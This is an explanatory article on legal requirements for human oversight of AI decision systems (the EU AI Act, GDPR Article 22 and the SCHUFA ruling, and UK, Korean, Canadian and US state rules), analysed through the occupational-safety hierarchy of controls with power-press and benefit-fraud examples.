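# Human oversight requirements in AI law and the hierarchy of controls

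## What is the hierarchy of controls, and why does it rank human vigilance low?

Human oversight is the supervision of an AI system in use by a person who can understand it, override it or stop it. Several laws now require it. The best-known example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires it for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Other laws entitle people to have a human review a decision that a computer made about them. These rules protect people only if someone pays attention. Safety engineers were ranking safeguards of this kind long before the AI Act, in a system called the hierarchy of controls. They developed it for dust, noise and moving machinery, not software. A control is any measure that reduces the risk from a hazard, and a hazard is anything that could cause harm. The hierarchy ranks controls that work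 on their own above controls that work only when people do the right thing at the right moment.

### The five tiers

The most familiar version comes from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research body. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* has five tiers, arranged as an upside-down pyramid with the most preferred at the top. A power press shows how they differ. The press drives a shaped tool, called a die, onto a metal sheet with enough force to cut or bend it, and the same force can severely injure a hand. WorkSafeBC, British Columbia's workplace safety agency, lists punch press dies among machine hazards.

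1. Elimination removes the hazard at its source. The factory redesigns its product so that it needs no pressed parts. Buying the parts ready-made would also rid this factory of the hazard, though it moves the press to somebody else's.
2. Substitution puts something less dangerous in the hazard's place. Some older presses must finish a stroke once it has begun. A press that can stop partway does the same job with less risk.
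3. Engineering controls leave the hazard where it is but keep people away from it. Jensen (2007), in *Risk Reduction Strategies*, gives the example of a press with two start buttons. The operator needs both hands to trip the stroke, so both hands are at a safe distance when the die comes down.
4. Administrative controls change how people work. The factory trains its operators, forbids them to reach under the die while the power is on, and limits their hours so that nobody runs the press tired.
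5. Personal protective equipment is what the worker wears. Gloves help against the sharp edges of the sheet and earmuffs against the noise. Neither does anything about the die.

Two-hand buttons protect even a bored or distracted operator, who might break a rule against reaching in and lose a hand. An operator can still defeat the buttons by wedging one down, so NIOSH lists resistance to tampering among the features of a good engineering control.

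### The reasons for the order

NIOSH says the upper three tiers are more effective because they control exposure "without significant human interaction". Administrative controls and protective equipment need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. The ranking depends on how much a safeguard relies on people, whatever it is made of. A warning lamp, for example, is hardware, but it works only if the operator sees it.

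*Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017) sets out the hierarchy's assumptions. Accidents come from exposure to hazards, so removing the hazard should work best. People are fallible, so a control that blocks a mistake should work better than one that asks people not to make it. The hierarchy also assumes that higher controls are, on average, harder to design and install. The three researchers doubt that the ranking suits hospitals, but they used it to sort 42 safety measures planned by teams in four British hospitals. They classed as administrative a ward pharmacist who checked patients' medicine records and discussed any discrepancies with staff. They classed as engineering some prescribing software that would not release a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it. Both measures rely on a pharmacist's check, and the software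 guarantees that the check takes place but not that the pharmacist reads the prescription with care. Sorting measures this way involves judgment, and two of the researchers, working separately, agreed on 85.7% of the classifications.

The main early review of the doctrine is a chapter in *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace* (1985), a report the Office of Technology Assessment wrote for the US Congress. The Office argued that engineering controls work continuously without supervision, and that instruments can measure their performance. Respirators are much harder to check, because workers tend to be more careful when watched and an inspector cannot tell how they wear their masks on other days. The Office also cited an estimate that hearing protectors cut noise only about a third as much in real workplaces as in the laboratory.

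Most of that case compares engineering controls with respirators and earmuffs, the bottom tier. It covers rules, procedures and training much less. The argument about dependence on people readily applies to these too, but the measurements do not.

### Where administrative controls stand

Administrative controls come fourth in the five-tier version, above protective equipment, but they are the weakest tier in some shorter versions. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, a study of incident investigations in mental healthcare, uses a three-tier version common in health research, with administrative controls at the bottom. A four-step list for preventing injuries from the National Safety Council, a US safety organisation, put training third, after eliminating the hazard and guarding it, and before protective equipment.

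US regulators have sometimes placed administrative controls, the fourth tier, higher. The noise standard written by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, accepts "feasible administrative or engineering controls" without ranking one above the other. This makes some sense because administrative controls vary in how much they depend on vigilance. A rule that somebody must spot a fault whenever it occurs depends on it heavily, but a rota that halves each worker's hours beside a noisy machine doesn't require anyone to stay alert once the manager has drawn it up.

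### The three-step method

Product designers use a shorter ranking, the three-step method. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC set it out in *Safety aspects* (Guide 51, 2014), their guidance for people who write safety standards. Inherently safe design comes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for end users. For a press, safe design might mean an opening too narrow for a finger, a protective device might be the pair of buttons, and the information would be the manual.

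Guide 51's reason for its order resembles NIOSH's. Safety inherent in a product is likely to last, whereas even a well-designed guard can fail or be bypassed, and users may not follow instructions. An earlier ISO machinery standard (ISO, 2003) gave this reason in almost the same words. Guide 51 also bars designers from using information as a substitute for safe design or guards. It lists emergency stops alongside guards as a complementary measure, although they work only if someone presses them.

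Training has a less definite place in Guide 51, which leaves it out of the three steps and includes it, with supervision, only in a general list of measures that reduce risk. EU machinery law, which follows the same order, requires manufacturers to state any need for training in the last step, when they tell users what risks remain. Etherton et al., who evaluated a risk-assessment procedure for machinery, likewise put administrative controls, warnings, training and protective equipment in step three. Safeguards that consist of telling people what to do are therefore at the bottom of the three-step method.

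Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, tried applying the same ordering to the most capable general-purpose AI models. They ranked filtering the training data first, as the closest equivalent to safe design, then changes to the model, then monitoring and filters around the model, and finally documentation and tools that help other people protect themselves. They say monitoring mainly detects problems, and reduces risk only if an alert leads to a timely response such as human review. They are unsure how well the ranking transfers to AI. Filtering training data seems able to prevent a model from learning some complex scientific subjects, but it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Developers therefore cannot assume that the measure closest to the source of a risk will be the most effective.

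### Where the ranking came from

The idea predates the term "hierarchy of controls". Galley's *What is the Hierarchy of Controls?* traces it to Carl Hansen, who proposed in 1915 that engineers take responsibility for the hazards of their machines. The Office of Technology Assessment found an early statement of it in the commentary to a 1938 US standard: in granite cutting, it is better to draw the dust away with an exhaust system than to let it spread and then protect the worker from breathing it. A 1947 textbook called respirators a last line of defence.

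The National Safety Council introduced the hierarchy in the 1950s. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Reducing hazards with the Hierarchy of Controls* dates it to 1950, while Galley, who runs workshops on incident investigation, dates it to 1955. Neither quotes the original document.

The preference became legally binding in the United States in 1971, when OSHA issued its first standards. A paragraph on respirators, copied from a 1969 industry standard, required employers to keep the air clean by engineering measures as far as feasible. They could rely on respirators only where such measures were not feasible or not yet in place. Employers disliked the cost. In 1983 OSHA opened a review of the policy and received 132 comments. Employers mostly wanted freedom to choose respirators, and unions objected strongly. The Office of Technology Assessment had noticed that nearly every safety professional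 at OSHA's earlier hearings agreed that engineering controls were better, but many then explained why the policy did not apply to their own workplace. The Office judged the hierarchy "well-founded and protective".

The five-tier version became prominent after 2007, when NIOSH launched Prevention through Design, a programme to deal with hazards before anyone builds the machine or workplace. Researchers have shown less interest in the hierarchy than regulators have. *The Hierarchy of Controls as an Approach to Visualize the Impact*, a study of safety coordination at work, says the ranking has attracted little scientific attention. The hierarchy rests largely on the experience of safety professionals.

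### How people use the order

An employer choosing safeguards starts at the top of the hierarchy, uses what is feasible there, and moves down to deal with whatever risk remains. Lower tiers therefore normally supplement higher ones. OSHA's *Hazard Prevention and Control* advises employers to combine controls when no single one fully protects workers, and to use interim controls while they prepare lasting ones. Jensen describes a room containing flammable vapour, where ventilation keeps the concentration down, rules keep out sources of ignition, monitors detect a build-up, and an automatic system puts out any fire.

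Controlling a hazard at its source first leaves other protections in reserve. A factory that contains a toxic gas can still keep respirators for emergencies, but as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, a factory that starts with respirators has no backup. The higher tiers need a backup because they can fail too. Ventilation stops when the fan stops, and carbon tetrachloride, once a substitute for petroleum naphtha, proved to be toxic itself.

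OSHA's rules on toxic substances, as they stood in 1985, required employers to install feasible engineering controls even where these could not bring exposure below the legal limit, and only then to make up the difference with protective equipment. Some employers called this a waste, since their workers would need respirators anyway. The Office replied that respirators often fail, and that a worker whose respirator fails is better off in cleaner air.

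Galley thinks the usual labels, from "most effective" to "least effective", do harm because they discourage people from using protection that works. An oven mitt, for example, is effective protective equipment. He would rather rank controls by preference, according to how early they interrupt the chain of causes. NIOSH describes a preferred order based on general effectiveness, which covers both ideas and leaves room for exceptions.

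When organisations are free to choose, they tend to pick controls from the bottom of the hierarchy. Of the 42 measures that Liberati and colleagues sorted, 35 were administrative, six were engineering controls and one was a substitution. Cost is one reason. When OSHA reconsidered its lead standard, it estimated that a group of industries would pay nearly $130 million a year for engineering controls and about $78 million if they could use respirators. The estimate did not count any work lost because respirators hinder workers.

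### Automation bias and the human's place in the loop

When the hazard is a computer's wrong answer, vigilance can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking or to miss what the machine fails to flag. Psychologists named it in the 1990s, in research on aircraft cockpits. A doctor makes an error of commission by following a mistaken recommendation from diagnostic software against the evidence in the patient's notes, and an error of omission by overlooking a tumour because the software did not mark it. Even a diligent doctor can make these errors, because a tool that is right nearly every time gives people good reason to trust it and little practice in catching its mistakes.

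A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. For example, software may recommend refusing a loan, but a bank employee must confirm the refusal before it goes out. The equivalent at the power press is an operator who looks under the die before starting each stroke. The danger is that an employee with hundreds of cases a day can confirm them all out of habit, without reading any. Many writers also use "in the loop" loosely to mean any human involvement.

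A human on the loop monitors a system that acts by itself, and can intervene. For example, a bank's fraud filter blocks card payments as they arrive, while an analyst watches the results and can reverse a block or switch the filter off. At the press, the human on the loop is a supervisor who stands near the emergency stop while the machine feeds itself. If the person does nothing, the system carries on. The analyst has to notice a rare fault among thousands of ordinary events, work out what went wrong and act in time, and the filter may block a customer's payment before the analyst reads the first alert.

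## What do the laws require the human to do?

A law can require human involvement without requiring anyone to look at a particular case. Legislators have written four kinds of duty, and a bank that assesses loan applications with software would meet each one differently:

1. A duty to make oversight possible. The software's developer gives the bank a screen that explains each recommendation and a button that rejects it.
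2. A duty to staff the oversight. The bank appoints somebody to supervise the software, trains them and lets them overrule it.
3. A duty that a human decide. The software may recommend a refusal, but an employee has to take the decision.
4. A right to human review on request. The software may refuse the loan by itself, and an applicant who objects can have an employee reconsider.

A law involves a person in every case only if it requires a human to make the decision. The EU AI Act relies mainly on design and staffing duties. Data protection laws deal more with who decides and who can ask for a review.

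### Article 14: making oversight possible

The AI Act's oversight rules cover two groups of high-risk AI systems. The first is stand-alone systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and policing. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. With recruitment software, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the employer.

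Article 14 mainly binds the provider. Under its first paragraph, providers must design high-risk systems, including suitable interface tools, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026). The article does not define "effectively" or set the share of errors an overseer should catch. Under the second paragraph, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

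Paragraph 3 allows two types of oversight measure. The provider can build a measure into the system, where this is technically feasible. For example, recruitment software might block a rejection until somebody has opened the candidate's CV. The provider can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a recruiter read a tenth of the rejected CVs each week. Providers may use either type or both, so long as the measures are proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

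Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the provider must give the people assigned to oversight. For a recruiter, they would work like this:

- (a) Understanding the system's capacities and limitations, and monitoring it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The recruiter might need to know that the software often misreads foreign qualifications.
- (b) Remaining aware of automation bias, particularly where the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.
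- (c) Interpreting the output correctly. A score of 70 could mean that a candidate ranked above 70% of applicants, or that the software gives the candidate a 70% chance of doing well in the job.
- (d) Deciding not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregarding, overriding or reversing its output. The recruiter can interview somebody whom the software ranked last.
- (e) Intervening in the system's operation, or stopping it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For recruitment software, a safe state might mean that applications wait in a queue and nobody receives a rejection.

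The provider has to enable these things only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 does not require the overseer to do them. If a recruiter rejects 500 applicants based on the software's ranking without opening any of their CVs, the provider may still have fully complied, though other rules cover the employer's conduct.

The list also does not specify whether the human must be in the loop or on the loop. It includes the power to override an output, which suits a person in the loop, and a stop button, which suits a person on the loop. A provider could design for either arrangement, depending on the risk.

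Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by matching faces on camera against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if a stadium lawfully uses such a system and it identifies a spectator as someone banned for violence, two such members of staff must each confirm the match before a steward turns the spectator away. This paragraph requires humans to make the decision, and no other part of Article 14 makes a human check a condition of acting.

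The two-person rule in paragraph 5 does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of the technology, so the rule could apply mainly to other users.

Article 26 still places a weaker limit on police. When they search recorded footage for a face, they may not use the system's output as the sole basis for a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person. One officer's confirmation could be enough to meet this requirement.

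### Article 26: staffing the oversight

Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Article 14 would otherwise achieve little, because a deployer could give the controls to nobody, or to somebody who could not use them.

Authority is the easiest of these to test. A clerk who needs a manager's permission to depart from the software's recommendation doesn't have it. Support is vaguer. It could include enough time for each case and access to the original documents, but Article 26 doesn't mention either, and it sets no maximum caseload or ratio of overseers to decisions. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, but paragraph 3 leaves them free to organise their own staff in doing so. Unless the instructions forbid it, an employer could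 assign one well-trained recruiter to oversee software that ranks thousands of candidates a day.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. They must keep any system-generated logs they control for at least six months. If those logs record overrides, an inspector could see whether the overseer ever disagreed with the software. Deployers must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

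The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, weakened a related duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not, previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now take measures to help staff develop this knowledge, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendment did not change the requirement that overseers of high-risk systems have the necessary competence and training.

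South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a much shorter oversight rule. Article 34 requires businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, or products and services based on it, to provide for human management and supervision of the system. High-impact AI includes systems for loan screening, hiring, medical devices and nuclear safety. The duty covers both design and staffing in a single phrase, with nothing like the EU's list of five abilities. Enforcement is light too. The science ministry can order a business to correct a breach and fine it up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) if it ignores the order. It also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

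### When the EU duties begin

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed stand-alone uses. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline, and set two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the listed stand-alone uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

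The EU legislators gave two main reasons: the technical standards that would show providers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The missing standards matter a good deal for oversight because Article 14 itself does not explain words such as "effectively" and "proportionate".

Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies sold after that date. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 could still sell new copies of it in 2030, and neither the company nor its customers would have to meet the oversight duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whenever they first went on sale.

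The amendment may also narrow the duties for some products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where other EU product laws already give equal or better protection, and in those cases it can limit individual requirements, including Article 14. Machinery no longer falls under the AI Act's main regime, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the separate machinery regulation.

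### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The EU's Court of Justice reads the right as a prohibition, so it protects people without their having to object.

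Article 22 allows an organisation to take a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore requires a human to decide by default and, under these two exceptions, gives the person a right to human review instead.

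Most disputes concern the word "solely". An organisation can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends, and the article does not define how much human involvement is enough. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, token involvement is not enough. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

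The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test in 2023, in a case that drivers brought against Uber. Uber had deactivated their accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and argued that staff had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that the staff had played much more than a symbolic role.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice considered another way of avoiding Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and an explanation of her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it made no decisions, since it had only supplied the score and the lender had refused the loan.

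The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned in three steps:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning in the GDPR and can include the result of a calculation about somebody's creditworthiness.
2. The score significantly affected the applicant, because the German court had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.
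3. Looking only at the lender's final step would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA would escape Article 22, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The ruling makes the human's actual behaviour legally important. A lender's employees may have full authority to ignore the score, but if they almost never do, the score can still count as the decision. The Court did not say how often a lender must depart from the score to avoid drawing strongly on it. A firm that wants to stay outside Article 22 would need evidence that its reviewers use other information and sometimes reach a different result.

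A score that falls under Article 22 can be lawful, but only if the credit agency qualifies for one of the three exceptions. The Court left it to the German court to examine whether a national statute provided a valid exception.

### The proposed amendment to Article 22

Article 22 has not changed, but the EU is debating an amendment that the Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify several digital laws. The amendment is in a separate bill from the one that delayed the AI Act. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objected that the amendment would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

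National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted that part. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed signs that the Council had dropped the structural change. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the Council's compromise text kept the prohibition and its exceptions.

The same text would still make the contract exception easier to use. Currently, a lender relying on it must argue that an automated decision is necessary for the contract, and a critic can reply that an employee could have made the decision instead. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft the Council circulated in May, would remove that objection, because the fact that a human could also make the decision would not prevent the organisation from automating it. If several automated methods worked equally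 well, the organisation should choose the least intrusive. The prohibition would formally remain, but for more decisions, a right to ask for a review afterwards could replace the requirement that a human decide.

The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament had not yet settled its own, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Talks between the institutions had still not begun on 23 November, according to Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (2026). Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner responsible, hoped Parliament would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, but an adviser to one of its members expected its negotiations to run past February.

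### Decisions reserved for people

Canada's federal government decides how much human involvement a system needs based on what is at stake. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019 and was last revised in June 2025. The directive covers software that assists an official as well as software that replaces one, so a department cannot avoid it by keeping an employee at the end of the process.

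Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. These range from Level I, where the effects on people are minor and brief, to Level IV, where they are very serious and irreversible. Systems at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and people must also be involved at defined points earlier in the process. Departments must train the employees concerned and tell the public how to challenge a decision. The directive is an internal government rule and does not apply to private companies.

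In several US states, only a clinician may decide that a health insurer will not pay for medical care because the patient does not need it. Insurers use software to sort requests for treatment, and legislators feared that it was rejecting requests that no doctor had reviewed.

- California's law, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may make that judgment, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.
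- Texas legislated later in 2025. Firms that review treatment requests for insurers may not use an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part, though they may use one for administrative support and to detect fraud.
- In Arizona, since the middle of 2026, an insurer's medical director must personally review each denial based on medical necessity. The director has to exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

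California bars software from turning a patient down but lets insurers automate approvals. Legislators were evidently more worried about a wrongful refusal, which can harm the patient, than about a wrongful approval, which costs the insurer money.

Of the three laws, Arizona's comes closest to regulating how the reviewer reasons. California's law specifies the material the clinician must consider, but a clinician could skim it and then agree with the software. Arizona's law forbids that because it requires independent judgment, although an inspector would find it hard to prove a violation from a signature. None of the three laws sets a minimum review time.

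### Review on request

Britain kept the EU's Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by automated means alone on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The older, stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

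For most decisions, Britain now gives people a right to human review instead of presuming that a human will decide. A lender can let software refuse a loan, and an employee has to get involved only if the applicant complains.

The British Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rested on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. The *SCHUFA* ruling came after Britain left the EU and does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

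South Korea also gives individuals rights, through its privacy law rather than its AI Basic Act. Since March 2024, people have been able to ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision and to refuse one that significantly affects their rights or obligations.

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024. Under that text, a person who received an adverse decision about matters such as a job, a loan or housing could correct wrong data and appeal. The appeal had to allow human review "if technically feasible", unless an appeal was not in the person's interest, for instance because delay might endanger their life. Legislators postponed the law's start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026 and kept negotiating a narrower replacement, so the 2024 text may not match what Colorado now requires.

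California's privacy regulator has written the most detailed definition of human involvement. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. Significant decisions include those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The regulations cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must meet three conditions:

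1. They know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
2. They review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision.
3. They have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Consumers can opt out of having covered technology make a significant decision about them. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. There are also exceptions for some hiring, admission and work-allocation decisions. A company whose employees meet all three conditions in every case falls outside these rules, so its customers and job applicants get neither the opt-out nor the appeal.

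## Is a human oversight duty an administrative control?

A human oversight duty is mostly an administrative control. NIOSH ranks a safeguard by how much it relies on people, and nearly every power that Article 14 of the AI Act gives an overseer protects people only when the overseer uses it. However, the article also lets a provider comply by building in limits that work without anyone's attention, but doesn't require them. Some researchers also think that overseers do something more active than the word "administrative" suggests.

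Whether the Act also ranks oversight below other safeguards, as the hierarchy would, depends on the kind of product the AI is in.

### Article 14 under NIOSH's test

A simple way to apply the test is to imagine that the overseer has stopped paying attention and ask whether the safeguard still reduces the risk. The table shows the results for the European Commission's current text of Article 14.

| Provision | What the provider supplies | What depends on a person |
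|---|---|---|
| 3(a) Built-in measures | Anything from a warning message to a hard block | Everything for a warning, nothing for a block |
| 3(b) Measures for the deployer | Instructions | Carrying them out |
| 4(a) Understanding and monitoring | Manuals, dashboards | Learning the system's limits and noticing when something is wrong |
| 4(b) Automation bias | Reminders, training material | Doubting an output that is usually right |
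| 4(c) Interpretation | Explanations of each output | Reading and understanding them |
| 4(d) Override | A way to reject the output | Deciding that the output is wrong |
| 4(e) Stop | A button and a safe way to halt | Spotting trouble and pressing the button in time |
| 5 Two-person confirmation | Perhaps a lock that holds back a match until two people confirm it | Comparing the faces with care |

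Point 4(b) is the most purely administrative control in the table. A provider can warn a recruiter that people trust software too readily, but only the recruiter can act on that warning, even late on a Friday with sixty applications left to read. The stop button is partly an engineering control, because the halt is built into the system, and partly an administrative one, because a person must decide to use it.

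Built-in measures under paragraph 3(a) could belong to more than one tier. A company that sells loan software might add a panel showing the main reasons for each refusal, or it might restrict the software to either approving an application or passing it to an employee. Either measure could satisfy Article 14, but the panel is useless if the employee ignores it, whereas the restriction prevents automatic refusals whatever employees do.

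Strictly speaking, Article 14 is a duty to supply controls, not a control itself. The controls it names are mostly administrative, but it lets the provider choose better ones.

### A worked example: benefit fraud

Suppose that a welfare agency uses AI to flag claims that look fraudulent, and suspends payment while it investigates. The AI Act treats systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits as high-risk. The hazard is a wrong flag, which could leave an honest claimant unable to pay the rent. The agency could choose a control from any tier:

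1. Elimination. The government replaces the income-tested benefit with a flat payment for every child. Nobody can misreport their income to get it, so the agency has no income fraud to look for.
2. Substitution. The agency replaces the AI's risk score with a direct comparison between the income on the form and the employer's payroll records. The comparison can still be wrong, but it points to a particular discrepancy that the claimant can explain.
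3. Engineering control. The payment system rejects any suspension until 30 days after the agency has sent the claimant a letter. No caseworker can skip the wait, however busy or convinced.
4. Administrative control. A caseworker reads the file before approving a suspension. The agency trains its caseworkers and limits the number of flags each one handles.
5. Personal protective equipment. The nearest equivalent is whatever claimants use to defend themselves, such as saved payslips, an adviser or an appeal.

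The main difficulty with the analogy is that the caseworker operates the system but the claimant is the person in danger. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines an operator as someone who installs, runs, adjusts, cleans or repairs a machine, and an exposed person as anyone wholly or partly inside its danger zone. The operator of a power press is often also the exposed person, and so has a strong reason to be careful. A caseworker loses nothing by approving a wrong flag, and may have an incentive to approve it if managers count the money caseworkers recover.

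Machinery law protects people other than the operator, and one of its rules fits the claimant's situation rather well. The operator must be able to check from the controls that nobody is in the danger zone, or the machine must be unable to start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning, and people must have time to get out or prevent it from starting. For the welfare agency, the equivalents are a caseworker's check, an automatic block or, failing both, a letter that arrives early enough for the claimant to object.

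Engineering controls also have a bigger drawback here than at the press. A guard keeps out every hand while the press still stamps metal. The agency's 30-day wait applies to honest and dishonest claimants alike. If the software flags 1,000 claims in a month and 300 of the claimants are honest, the wait spares those 300 from losing their income without notice, but the agency also pays the other 700 for another month. To treat the two groups differently, somebody has to look at the evidence, and that review is a fourth-tier, administrative control.

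### The case against the label

One argument against treating human oversight as an administrative control is that the overseer is a working part of the system. The overseer watches what the system does, compares it with what it ought to do, and corrects the difference, which engineers call a feedback loop. A thermostat does the same for a boiler and would not be called an administrative control. By contrast, a safety notice or a rule against reaching under the die of a press stays the same whatever the press is doing.

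This is a fair description of the job, but it doesn't move the overseer up the hierarchy, because a feedback loop that relies on a person as its sensor stops working when that person looks away. The objection does identify a real advantage over other administrative controls, such as rotas, because an alert overseer can respond to a fault that nobody foresaw.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human roles by what would happen if the person did nothing. A human in the loop is constitutive because the process cannot produce a decision without that person. A human on the loop is corrective because that person can change or prevent a decision the system would otherwise make.

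The welfare agency could use a gate or a switch. With a gate, payments continue until a caseworker approves the suspension. With a switch, payments stop after 48 hours unless a caseworker objects. The results are much the same if the caseworker clicks through the list without reading it. But if the caseworker is off sick, all claimants keep their payments under the gate and lose them under the switch. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires moving parts to stop or be unable to start if a component of a protective device is missing or fails. A gate gives this kind of protection when the reviewer is absent, but not when the reviewer approves suspensions without reading them.

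Baum and Laux nevertheless argue that oversight under Article 14, which they class as corrective, may protect people better than the gate that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require. As Article 22 is worded, the test is whether a human took part in the decision, and an employee who approves everything unread has taken part. Article 14 requires effective oversight, which they take to mean oversight by a person who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene and substantially reduce its risks. Such a person need not handle every case. Caseworkers who each see one file at a time could easily miss that the software flags almost everyone with irregular earnings, but an analyst who samples a few hundred flags a month might notice the pattern and get it corrected.

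The argument compares a good switch with a bad gate, so it does not show that switches are better in general. It also relies on the wording of Article 22 alone, although data protection authorities already reject token human involvement. Baum and Laux acknowledge that a person on the loop must stay vigilant without the engagement that comes from making the decisions. They add that it is hard to specify how much risk reduction counts as substantial.

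Baum and Laux also describe a kind of human involvement that NIOSH would rank above an administrative control. A person on the loop can act while the system is running, at periodic reviews, or in advance, by setting limits on what the system may do and revising them with experience. For example, an official at the welfare agency might program the payment system never to suspend payments to a household with a newborn baby. Once set, this limit works without anyone's attention, so it is an engineering control even though a human chose it. Baum and Laux would count this as human oversight only if the official is also prepared to monitor the system and intervene.

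Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make a different distinction, between control and oversight. They use "control" more narrowly than safety engineers do, for technical and management measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for activities that are part of governance or happen after the event, often to detect failures, correct them or encourage people to prevent the next one. Article 14 covers both under the name "human oversight". A caseworker who stops the software while it is running exercises control in this sense, while a manager who studies last month's overrides provides oversight. Manheim and Homewood point out that oversight can prevent harm only through some control. The analyst who discovers the problem with irregular earnings, for example, prevents no harm until someone changes the software or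 stops the suspensions.

They also show that the classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Their example is an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. The inspector oversees the system from outside if the system is only the machinery, but is part of it if the system is the whole line. They regard the choice of boundary as a management decision with practical consequences.

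An advantage of the wider boundary is that it makes caseworkers part of the system, so the welfare agency has to plan for their mistakes as it would for the failure of any other part. But redrawing the boundary doesn't change how many honest claimants lose their money.

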